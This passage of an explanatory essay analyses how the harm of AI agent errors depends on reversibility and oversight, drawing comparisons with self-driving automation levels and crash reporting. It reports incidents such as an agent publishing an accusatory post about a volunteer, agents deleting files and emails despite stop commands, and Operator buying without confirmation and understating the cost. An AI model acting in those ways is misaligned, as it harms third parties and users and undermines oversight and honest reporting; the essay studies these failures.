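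Longer tasks are a sign of better reliability, since an agent can complete a long chain of steps only if it leaves few errors uncorrected. If one uncorrected error makes a task fail, an agent that completes half of its hundred-step tasks makes an uncorrected error on about 0.7% of steps. To complete half of its thousand-step tasks, it would need to lower that rate to about 0.07%. But if users respond by giving the better agent tasks ten times as long, half of the tasks will still fail.

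It is harder to say how fast the error rate per step is falling. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR also stresses that its time horizons measure how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a task that takes a person a week doesn't require an agent to run unattended for a week.

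METR estimates that Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on 5-hour tasks, while the longest turns in Anthropic's own data last about 42 minutes. Anthropic noted that the two figures are not directly comparable, but concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because METR's tests have no real-world consequences and few people would leave an agent alone with a live database if it succeeded only half the time.

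### Is oversight fading or changing?

Anthropic interprets its figures as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), so giving up step-by-step approval may reduce oversight only slightly if it was mostly a formality. Claude Code also returns some control to users by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic therefore advises against rules that require a person to approve every action, and recommends focusing on whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

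The same figures also fit a gradual loss of oversight. Interruptions per turn rose, but a longer turn gives the user more actions to interrupt. If experienced users set off 12 actions per turn and new users 5, as experts and novices did in Anthropic's later analysis, then interruptions fell from about 1 to 0.75 per hundred actions. This estimate is rough, because expertise at a task isn't the same as time spent with the tool. Most interruptions may not be corrections. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or fixing a mistake, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

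Anthropic also reports that among its own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. It takes the fall to mean that the agent needed less help, and the rise in interruptions among customers to mean that they were watching. Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the number of interruptions alone can't show whether oversight is working.

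The figures show that people check fewer actions one by one, but not whether they catch fewer errors, because Anthropic did not measure how often users stopped a harmful action before it took effect. The timing matters because an interruption, unlike an approval, often comes after several actions have gone through. In terms of the harm formula, approval mainly lowers the chance that an error propagates, while interruption mainly limits the damage, as a five-minute trading halt would have done at Knight. A user who notices a bad pattern after 10 of 100 file edits can prevent the other 90, but one who notices a mistaken payment a second after the agent has sent it can only try to get the money back.

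## Which actions can be undone

Severity is the harm left after repair, so it depends on how often someone manages to undo the damage in time. If $r$ is the chance of that,

$$\text{severity} = r \times \text{cost of repair} + (1-r) \times \text{lasting loss}.$$

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of a small firm's records. Restoring the folder takes $100 of someone's time, and losing it for good would cost $10,000. If the firm can restore it nine times out of ten, the severity is

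$$0.9 \times \$100 + 0.1 \times \$10{,}000 = \$1{,}090.$$

With better backups, $r$ might be 0.99, and the severity would be $199. The agent would make just as many errors and as many would get through, but each would do 82% less harm on average. To reduce harm as much by improving the model, its developer would have to cut the error rate by a factor of more than five.

When the chance of recovery is 0.9, nearly all of the severity comes from the one case in ten in which the folder is lost for good. At 0.99, about half comes from the cost of routine repairs, so even perfect backups would save only another $99 per error. Including the cost of failed repairs would add only $10 to the severity at 0.9 and $1 at 0.99.

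A repair succeeds only if somebody notices the damage while it can still be repaired and the repair then works. If a backup lasts 30 days, the owner has a 95% chance of noticing the damage within that time, and the backup restores properly 95% of the time, then $r$ is about 0.90. Leaving an agent unattended can therefore make its errors more severe, even with equally good backups, because people notice the damage later.

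*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for undoing an action exactly. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent must already have the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider must have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log might record the earlier state in full but give the user no way to restore it.

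If exact restoration is impossible, compensation may be good enough, as when a shop refunds a purchase but keeps the delivery fee. *POLAR* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent's actions can be undone before they run, gives full weight to an action with an exact inverse. If an action can only be compensated for, the system reduces that weight by the loss that would remain. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that change course partway through a task, also treats an action as irreversible when compensation is possible but costs too much. If a data-recovery company charged $5,000 to retrieve files worth $200, a firm would not pay, and the $200 loss would be permanent.

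| Kind of action | What undoing it needs | Who bears the loss | How long the window lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on a screen | A reader who spots the mistake and ignores the text | The reader, or the person the text is about | Until someone relies on it |
| Sent message | Nothing is enough once the recipient has read it | The sender, the recipient and anyone the message exposes | Seconds, if the mail program delays sending |
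| Change to personal files | A complete earlier copy and permission to restore it | The owner, and others who use the files | As long as the copy lasts, often a few weeks |
| Card payment | A refund from the seller or a successful dispute through the bank | The cardholder, the seller or the bank, depending on the dispute | Usually weeks |
| Cryptocurrency transfer | A recipient willing to send the money back | The owner of the wallet | Until the network confirms the transfer, often seconds or minutes |
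| Physical movement | Moving things back, if nothing is broken, spilled or hurt | Whoever is nearby, and the owner of the equipment | Until something irreversible happens, sometimes under a second |

### Text and messages

A wrong answer in a chat window is easy to undo until somebody uses it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public databases. In one, the consultancy Deloitte delivered an A$440,000 report to an Australian government department with invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm found the errors only after publication, so a public document had to be corrected.

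A correction may also fail to last. Microsoft's Copilot falsely said that a German journalist had committed crimes he had only reported on. Microsoft removed the false text, but new versions appeared after three days because the system generates each answer anew. Wang and colleagues found 42 incidents in which the people affected had no effective way to repair the harm, and in 22 of them a person was involved at every step. Using AI only for advice therefore doesn't guarantee a high $r$, especially when the person harmed is not the user.

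For its *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI ran its web-browsing agent, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling tasks it expected from users, such as buying things and managing email. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were reversible within a few minutes, and OpenAI judged the other five to be irreversible to some degree or possibly severe.

About 62% of the errors were easily reversed, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 86%. The five errors labeled bad also differ in how easily they can be undone. One was an email to the wrong recipient, which nobody can take back. Two were bulk removals of email labels, which a user could reapply if there were a record of which messages had carried them. One was a reminder to take medication on the wrong date, which is trivial to fix before the dose is due and possibly dangerous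 afterwards. The last was a wrong item in a food order.

OpenAI reports that asking users to confirm consequential actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Confirmation lowers the propagation probability but does not change $r$. In a test on 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it should have, so in reporting 90%, OpenAI seems to assume that users stop nearly every mistake they are shown.

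Deleting a sent message doesn't erase what the recipient has learned from it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Gmail's "undo send" button works only because Gmail holds the message for up to 30 seconds before sending it. An undo button can also give users false confidence. *Task-State Governance* (2026) proposes a rollback screen for agents that operate graphical interfaces. The screen marks which effects the system cannot compensate for, to avoid a "dangerous illusion of complete reversibility".

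Messages can also harm people who never used the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected code from an autonomous agent because an AI had written it. The agent researched him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. The agent's owner could take down the post but could not control what readers had concluded about the volunteer.

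### Personal files and inboxes

Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, to tidy a desktop. The user could not see which files the agent was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the photographs were recovered. If a cloud service still held copies, the user may have lost only an afternoon, but without copies the same mistake caused a permanent loss.

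When an agent deletes files, the command it uses can matter as much as which files it deletes. Google's coding agent Antigravity was asked to clear one project's cache and deleted a whole drive partition. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. If the agent had moved the same files to the recycle bin, the error would have been just as bad, but the owner could probably have reversed it in minutes. Allowing agents only recoverable deletions raises $r$ without improving the model. Coding agents have destroyed company databases in much the same way.

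Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. An alignment director at Meta watched an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued until she got to her computer and ended the program. By then, more than 200 emails were permanently gone. She had noticed the error almost at once, but quick detection could not bring those emails back.

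Restoring a file from a perfect backup can erase work done since the backup was made. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit a file, added a later edit to represent a colleague's work, and then tried to undo the program's edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original file but erased the colleague's work in all eight trials. A method that merged the changes kept that work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. An edit therefore becomes harder to undo without losing work as other people build on the file.

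A test of closing browser tabs with unsaved text gave a similar result. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from an editor that allows formatting. The browsers were set up differently, so the browser itself may not explain the whole difference, but "close tab" has no single value of $r$. This counts against a ratio in *Revisable by Design* that treats a task's reversibility as fixed by its tools and known before the agent starts. The ratio may be a reasonable first guess, but it leaves out what the website stores and what other people do next.

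### Card payments

A Washington Post journalist, in an account republished by the NZ Herald, asked Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had logged it in to his grocery accounts, which gave it access to his saved cards. He walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later his credit-card app alerted him to a purchase on the delivery service Instacart. The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery, fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43, which Operator reported as $19.68.

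The agent should have asked before buying anything, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had fallen short of its safeguards. The journalist learned of the purchase from the card company's alert, not from the agent, which suggests that an independent record of payments can raise $r$ by helping people notice errors sooner. The lasting loss could not exceed $31. In OpenAI's tests, a later Operator model asked for confirmation 94% of the time, and before every financial transaction in the test set.

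The rules on disputed card payments predate AI shopping agents. In the United States, Regulation Z gives credit-card holders 60 days after a statement to dispute a billing error and limits their liability for unauthorised use to $50. It defines unauthorised use as use by a person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. A customer who logged an agent in to a shop with a saved card, and then received the order, may have trouble meeting that definition. The shop might still give a refund as a courtesy, but if it had followed its own checkout process correctly, it would have some reason to refuse.

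### Cryptocurrency transfers

People who send cryptocurrency by mistake usually have no bank to ask for a reversal. In February 2026, a user on X asked Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot built by an OpenAI employee, for 4 SOL (Solana's currency) to treat an uncle's tetanus. The bot tried to send a tip in a token named after itself, but sent all it had of that token.

Accounts of the size of the mistake vary. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated database entry, values the tokens at $441,000, while ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, values them at about $250,000. Many accounts say the bot meant to send $4, a figure that seems to come from its own post about trying to send someone "four dollars", quoted in Noelle's *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For* (2026). But Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops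 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reports that it meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about 52,439,000. At the lower valuation, the intended tip was worth about $250, so the bot sent a thousand times too much, not the sixty thousand times that the $4 figure implies.

Finance Magnates found no sign that anyone reversed the transfer. The recipient could reportedly sell the tokens for only about $40,000, because there were few buyers. The owner could hardly have sold them for much more, so the real loss was probably closer to $40,000 than $250,000. The tokens had been a gift from strangers, according to ForkLog.

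The case of aixbt, a bot that posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets, is less clearly an AI error. In March 2025 it sent about 55.5 ETH, worth roughly $106,000, to an attacker. The person who runs it said that someone had broken into its control panel and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation", according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). Wang and colleagues add that the attacker's instructions sat unseen in a queue until the money had gone. Someone checking the queue could have stopped the transfer, but it could not be undone afterwards.

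Protection only works before the transfer, so it has to be a limit, a delay or an approval. OpenAI had Operator refuse banking transactions and stock trades. It also found that the agent almost always copied wallet addresses by reading them off the screen, which led to mistakes in the random-looking strings. Bitcoin addresses contain a checksum that catches most typing errors, but it can't detect when the agent has accurately copied the wrong address.

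### Devices and physical movement

A robot arm that puts a bottle on the wrong shelf can move it back, but it can't restore a bottle that it drops and breaks. Waghmare and Sufi classify changes to physical things as at least hard to recover from, because recovery usually requires a person to be there.

Anthropic's sample of tool calls from its customers' agents included a cluster about moving containers of reactive chemicals in laboratories, including metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. Claude rated the cluster's average risk at 4.8 out of 10, one of the highest, and its autonomy at only 2.9, so people seem to have been giving fairly explicit instructions. If these were real actions and not simulations, the low autonomy would mean that a person had more chances to prevent a spill, but it would not make a spill reversible.

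A device can be hard to stop from a distance. An Alexa voice assistant in Germany began playing music at full volume at two in the morning while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it played until neighbours called the police, who entered the flat and unplugged it. The neighbours' lost sleep could not be restored. The Alexa was an older system, not an agent built on a large language model, but the owner would have the same problem with a newer one. In another case from Wang and colleagues, an Australian telecommunications firm's bot repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and each trip had used up someone's time before anyone could recall it.

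When the device is moving quickly, as a vehicle does, the window may close before a person can react at all.

### The 0.8% of actions that look irreversible

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the 998,481 tool calls in its sample, or about 8,000, were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. It also found that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

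The 0.8% of calls that are irreversible could still account for much of the expected harm. Suppose they are as likely as reversible calls to contain an error that gets through. There are 124 reversible calls for each irreversible one, so irreversible calls would cause half of all harm if their errors were 124 times as damaging. In the example of the firm's records, the $10,000 loss is 100 times the $100 repair, and at that ratio irreversible calls would cause about 45% of the harm. At a ratio of 1,000, they would cause 89%. People may check irreversible actions more carefully, which would lower the share, but an agent that cannot recognise such actions would not know when to ask.

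The chance of an irreversible call, like the chance of an error, grows with the length of a task. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a task of 100 calls would have about a 55% chance of including at least one. But they are probably concentrated in agents that write to customers or move money, and Anthropic acknowledges that high-stakes uses like these may not show up in its reassuring averages.

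Because Claude judged each call on its own, the 0.8% may miss a reversible change, such as a new setting, that causes an irreversible payment an hour later. The share also depends heavily on what is counted. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use, and 21.5% of them were irreversible. Most of the tools only look things up, and among those that change something the share was 57%. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's because they count each tool once, while Anthropic counted every use, and agents presumably spend most of their calls reading. The labels are uncertain, though. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI, he agreed with only 75 and rated 67 as harder to undo than first labelled.

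Any such percentage gives an email and a wiped disk equal weight. Suppose 1% of Anthropic's 8,000 irreversible calls wiped a disk, at a cost of $10,000 each, and the rest sent emails that would each do $5 of harm if they were wrong. If all 8,000 calls were errors, the 80 wiped disks would account for about 95% of the loss. Counting only irreversible actions also leaves out expensive repairs. Wiping a disk that has a good backup would not be included in the 0.8%, yet restoring the disk may cost far more than a misdirected email about opening hours.

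*POLAR* has the same limitation. Its reversibility score is zero for any action with an irreversible effect, whether the action sends a trivial message or destroys the only copy of someone's work. That is reasonable for judging whether an action can be undone, but not how much it matters. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite equally crude scoring in tests of web agents, where an agent that leaks a user's credit card and one that harmlessly stops to ask a question both get zero. Tuning an agent to such a test would not make it more likely to stop and ask than to leak the card.

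## Driving: who takes over when the software errs

An error in a moving car can cause a crash within seconds, so someone has to be ready to respond before the crash happens. SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels in a document called J3016. The levels mainly describe who must respond when the software fails, though people often read them as a ranking of how good the software is.

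### Who must respond at each level

The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes each level of automation partly by when a person has to drive.

| Level | What the software does | Who must respond when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sustained driving, though it may warn or brake in an emergency | The driver |
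| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The driver, who must supervise all the time |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who must supervise all the time |
| 3 | Drives under defined conditions | A person, after an alert or an obvious malfunction |
| 4 | Drives under defined conditions | The vehicle |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | The vehicle |

The defined conditions at Levels 3 and 4 can include the type of road, speed, weather and time of day. A level applies to one feature while that feature is on, so a car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 a minute later. The level also describes the role the design gives the driver, not what the driver does. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 2 is still responsible for watching it. Knowing the level is enough to identify who should catch an error, but not to predict how often they will.

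At Level 3, according to the previous edition, SAE International (2021), the software does all the driving and monitors its own performance, while the person only has to be receptive to an alert. The document compares this to noticing a fire alarm without having watched it. After the alert, the software keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over by themselves, but not in every situation. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), SAE's magazine, gives the example of a failure on a bridge with no hard shoulder. A Level 4 car must always be able to handle a failure without the person.

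### One missed car at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph when another car runs a stop sign and enters its path three seconds ahead. The software does not detect the other car.

At Level 2, the driver should be watching the road. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 196 feet to stop. The car covers 198 feet in three seconds, so it stops just in time. If the driver reacts one second later, perhaps after a glance at the dashboard, the car is still travelling at more than 36 mph when it hits. If the driver reacts two seconds later, the car hits before the driver brakes.

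At Level 3, the person may not be looking at the road, and the software can't alert them to a car it hasn't detected. J3016 does not require the driver to catch whatever the software misses, though people commonly assume that the driver must. Alerts help with problems the software can recognise, such as a broken radar sensor. In that case the software slows the car and asks the person to take over. If nobody responds, the car may be designed to stop in its lane.

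At Level 4, nobody is expected to respond to the missed car either. The response to the broken sensor changes, because the vehicle must now bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, prepares for this. Its cars have duplicate braking and steering mechanisms, and carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so one sensor may detect what another misses. Remote staff can send the car information and directions, but they don't drive it, and three seconds would hardly be long enough for them to help.

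Moving from Level 2 to Level 3 removes most of the human protection against errors the software doesn't detect. When the software does detect a fault, a person is still expected to take over at Level 3, but no longer at Level 4. If Level 2 drivers noticed in time 95% of the cars the software missed, Level 3 software would have to miss one-twentieth as many to be equally safe, ignoring anything other drivers do to avoid a crash.

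### What Waymo's trained operators prevented

It is usually impossible to know how many crashes a watchful driver has prevented, because they didn't happen. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, estimated the number by simulating what Waymo's software would have done each time a human operator took over, if the operator had left it alone. Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator in the driver's seat, and 65,000 miles there between January 2019 and September 2020 with nobody behind the wheel. The study counted every contact with another road user, however slight, including one in which someone bumped into a stationary car.

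The paper reports 47 contacts, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. Two of the 29 also happened, in a milder form than simulated, because the operator took over too late to avoid them. One of the 18 happened in a car with no operator. In the 6.1 million miles with operators, there were therefore 19 real contacts, and there would have been 46 without takeovers, or about 2.4 times as many. The operators prevented 27 of the 46, so about 41% still happened.

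That 41% averages two very different kinds of contact. In 13 of the 19 real contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, usually while the Waymo car was stopped or nearly stopped, and an operator can do little to prevent that. The simulation produced 31 contacts that were not rear-end, and at most six of them happened, so the operators prevented at least 25, or about 80%.

The operators also made a difference to the worst events. Eight of the 47 were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those were simulated. One of the three real ones was the collision without an operator, in which another car ran into the back of the Waymo. When an operator was present, two events of this severity happened instead of seven. These numbers are small, and none of the 47 events would have been likely to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Schwall and colleagues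 acknowledge that 6.1 million miles is too few to say anything useful about how often such injuries would occur.

The 65,000 miles without an operator are a much weaker test. At the simulated rate of 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles, the expected number over that distance is about half a contact, and there was one. Waymo also extended this part of the study to September 2020 in order to include that collision, which makes the rate look higher than it would with an end date chosen in advance.

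Nearly all of the simulated contacts, including the eight most serious, involved someone else making a mistake or breaking a traffic rule, so they are not a count of software errors. The operators were partly compensating for other drivers, as any good driver does. They also took over far more often than necessary. Fewer than one takeover in a thousand led to a simulated contact, which implies at least 27,000 takeovers, most of them for reasons unrelated to safety. An unnecessary takeover in a car has almost no downside, so operators can be cautious.

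### How the simulation works

The simulation starts from the car's position, speed and sensor recordings at the moment of the takeover. Waymo ran the software version that had been in the car and calculated the path the car would have followed for the next few seconds. It then compared this path with the recorded movements of everyone else on the road. If the paths never overlapped, Waymo counted no contact.

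If they did overlap, the recorded movements might no longer be realistic. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps going, so the driver behind doesn't need to brake. In the simulation, the Waymo car slows and the vehicle behind follows its recorded path into it, although a real driver would probably have slowed too. Waymo replaced the other driver's recorded path with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. If the vehicles still collided, it estimated the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

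The result depends on how the simulation models the other driver. In one event, a vehicle came towards the Waymo car at night on the wrong side of the road. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph, because Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver would have swerved, there would be seven worst events instead of eight. The model also gives only one response to each situation, although real people vary, and it leaves out secondary collisions. The simulation can also miss collisions, since a distracted driver might have hit a Waymo car that escapes in the simulation.

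These weaknesses probably don't overturn the main result. The ratio would fall from 2.4 to about 1.9 if a third of the 27 prevented contacts would never have happened, and rise to about 2.9 if the simulation missed ten more. But outsiders can't easily check the model's accuracy because Waymo built it from its own methods, and the company published the study partly to increase public confidence. The study also describes software from 2019, and current crash rates are based on much larger records.

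### Why ordinary drivers are a weaker fallback

Waymo chose operators with good driving records and trained them in defensive driving and the dangers of fatigue. It had strict rules about phones and continually monitored operators for drowsiness. The operators' whole job was to watch the road and the software. Schwall and colleagues expected them to avoid collisions better than people driving normally, and warned against applying the results to the general population. The owner of a Level 2 car usually has no such training and may have bought the feature to relax.

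On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit a truck that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer at 74 mph, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the trip from the car's data in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The NTSB found no sign that the software detected the truck. The automatic emergency braking did not activate, and neither the driver nor the car braked.

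Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, about 1%. It showed a warning seven times and sounded a chime six times. But the sensor measured force on the steering wheel, which is only a rough sign of attention. A driver can watch the road with no hands on the wheel, or hold the wheel while looking at a phone. The driver's lack of any reaction to the truck is better evidence of inattention.

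The truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds, according to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), as reported by Fortune (2017). At 74 mph, the car covers about 760 feet in that time. With the same reaction time and braking as in the stop-sign example, a driver needs about 424 feet to stop, so an attentive driver could have stopped with about three seconds to spare.

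NHTSA found no defect in the car. The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention from relying too much on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design contributed by allowing the driver to stop paying attention for so long. This treats the driver's behavior as something the design can change, which seems right, because a level of automation that depends on constant supervision becomes less safe when drivers stop supervising it.

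Tesla later shortened the time before the first warning. On a highway at more than 45 mph, the car would warn the driver after two minutes without hands on the wheel, or three if there was a vehicle ahead. If the driver ignored three warnings, automatic steering would turn off for up to an hour. A car at 74 mph travels almost two and a half miles in two minutes. The Williston driver's last input, a change to the cruise speed, came 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash. If such an input restarted the timer, even the new warning would have come after the crash.

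In March 2019 a Tesla Model 3 drove under a semitrailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. *Tesla's Autopilot was engaged before fatal Florida crash* (Cook, 2019) reports that the driver had engaged Autopilot about 10 seconds earlier and that neither the driver nor the system stopped the car. A warning that takes minutes to appear would have come far too late.

Professional operators can fail in the same way. On March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each change discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It recognised that a collision was about to happen 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking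 for a second. Uber had added this delay to prevent sudden stops for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator had been watching a video on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

Because a person was there to brake, Uber could accept software that hesitated, and the operator presumably came to trust software that had driven the same route many times. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. The investigators criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly. The Tempe operator held the same kind of job as Waymo's operators, so job title and training alone can't explain Waymo's results. Monitoring the operators may matter just as much.

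### The Cruise collision: a car that moved again

A driverless car has no driver to get distracted, but it also has no one to get out and look after a crash. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to about 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

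Any driver might have had difficulty avoiding the first impact, but the car then moved again because of the software's own fallback response. An outside review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its response to side impacts was to leave the traffic lane. A human driver would almost certainly have known that someone was under the car and would have had strong reason to stay still.

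Under SAE International's J3016, a car can reach a minimal risk condition by stopping where it is or by moving out of traffic. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) had already called the term ambiguous. Pulling over is often the safer choice, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the software had the wrong information about what had just happened. In the harm formula, the first error had already caused harm, and the fallback made that harm more severe.

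California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars about three weeks later, and in November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after similar collisions. Because the cars ran the same software, one update could correct them all, but until then any of them could have made the same mistake. One collision is not enough to estimate how often driverless cars make this mistake.

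### Where the comparison with software agents holds

Someone supervising a coding agent is in much the same position as a Level 2 driver, watching a system that is usually right. An agent that stops to ask a question resembles a Level 3 car alerting its driver, and neither can ask for help with a problem it hasn't detected. For example, an agent that picks the wrong database without detecting any uncertainty won't stop to ask. People may also supervise agents less closely than they supervise cars, since many experienced users no longer approve each action.

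Self-driving cars are used under much more controlled conditions than coding agents, though. Waymo's driverless cars in the study stayed in one part of the Phoenix area, on roads with speed limits up to 45 mph, and out of heavy rain and dust storms. In each new place, the company starts with manual driving, then uses trained operators, and removes them only after a separate safety review. A user can switch a coding agent to a more autonomous mode in a second and give it a task that nobody has tested. A company can create something like an operating domain by limiting which tools and folders the agent can use, but it's much harder to define which requests are inside it.

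Driving is also one well-defined task, and a collision is easy to recognise. When an agent changes a setting incorrectly, the damage may appear weeks later, and people may disagree about whether the change was an error. Waymo needed to simulate only a few seconds of traffic, but a company might need to simulate days of its own business to find out what a rejected command would have done.

Waymo's method would still work for some actions. A company could record every command that its staff rejected, run each one on a copy of the database, and count how many would have destroyed data. Comparing that count with the number of harmful commands that staff let through would show what share of harmful errors approval catches, which can't be worked out from Anthropic's figures on interruptions.

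Agents have an advantage over cars because they can usually wait. An agent can hold a deletion until someone has had time to read the command, while a car at 45 mph can't pause before a junction to ask. But stopping isn't always harmless. An agent that halts halfway through moving a customer database may leave some orders in the old system and some in the new one. If it then tries to recover by deleting what looks like a failed copy, it can destroy the only complete records, much as the Cruise car did its worst damage while trying to get out of the way.

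## Driving: what crash records show at each level

Waymo's 2020 study had to use simulation to estimate how many crashes its operators prevented. There are now many more records of real crashes, because NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report them since 2021. Its rule, the Standing General Order, applies to the makers and operators that NHTSA names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. The order covers Level 2 systems, which a driver supervises, and *automated driving systems*, NHTSA's term for Levels 3 to 5.

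### What companies have to report

A crash counts if the software was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The minimum severity depends on the automation level. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the thresholds from the order's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025.

| What happened | Level 2 | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
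| None of these, but a vehicle needed towing | No report | Report within five days |
| Only property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | Report by the middle of the next month |

NHTSA requires more crash reporting for automated driving systems than for Level 2 systems because automated systems do all the driving. Its records therefore include a crash in which a robotaxi reverses into a lamp post at 3 mph and cracks a tail light, but not the same crash in a Level 2 car.

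NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a year from automated systems and 3,704 reports from Level 2 systems. About 2,615 of the 5,425 are minor crashes that Level 2 makers don't have to report, and without them the automated total is lower than the Level 2 total. Neither comparison accounts for distance driven. Tesla's Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), covered nearly 2 billion miles in 2025, according to *Article 39*, a Tesla dashboard supporting its application for European approval. Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271 million miles in their entire history.

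The order does not require companies to report mileage, and NHTSA declined to add that requirement when commenters asked for it. The agency describes the order as a way to detect defects early, not to compare technologies.

The Level 2 count also misses crashes. A company has to report only the crashes it learns about, and most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that a maker whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes simply because it knows about more of them. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* gives two examples involving Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise. Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio two weeks later, from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators contacted the company.

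The records for automated systems have the opposite problem, because they include many trivial events. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, tried to compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) said it had to exclude 25% of the records it examined because the event was not on a public road, was not a crash, or happened while a person was driving. It judged 78% of the remaining crashes to be milder than those people usually report to police, which left about one record in six. The 2025 amendment has since removed some minor crashes, but IIHS could not say whether the new data match police records.

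Reports under the order provide little information about Level 3 because the form groups Levels 3 to 5 together. IIHS asked NHTSA to separate them, since a Level 3 car still relies on a person to take over. Until NHTSA does, nobody can calculate a Level 3 crash rate from that field.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

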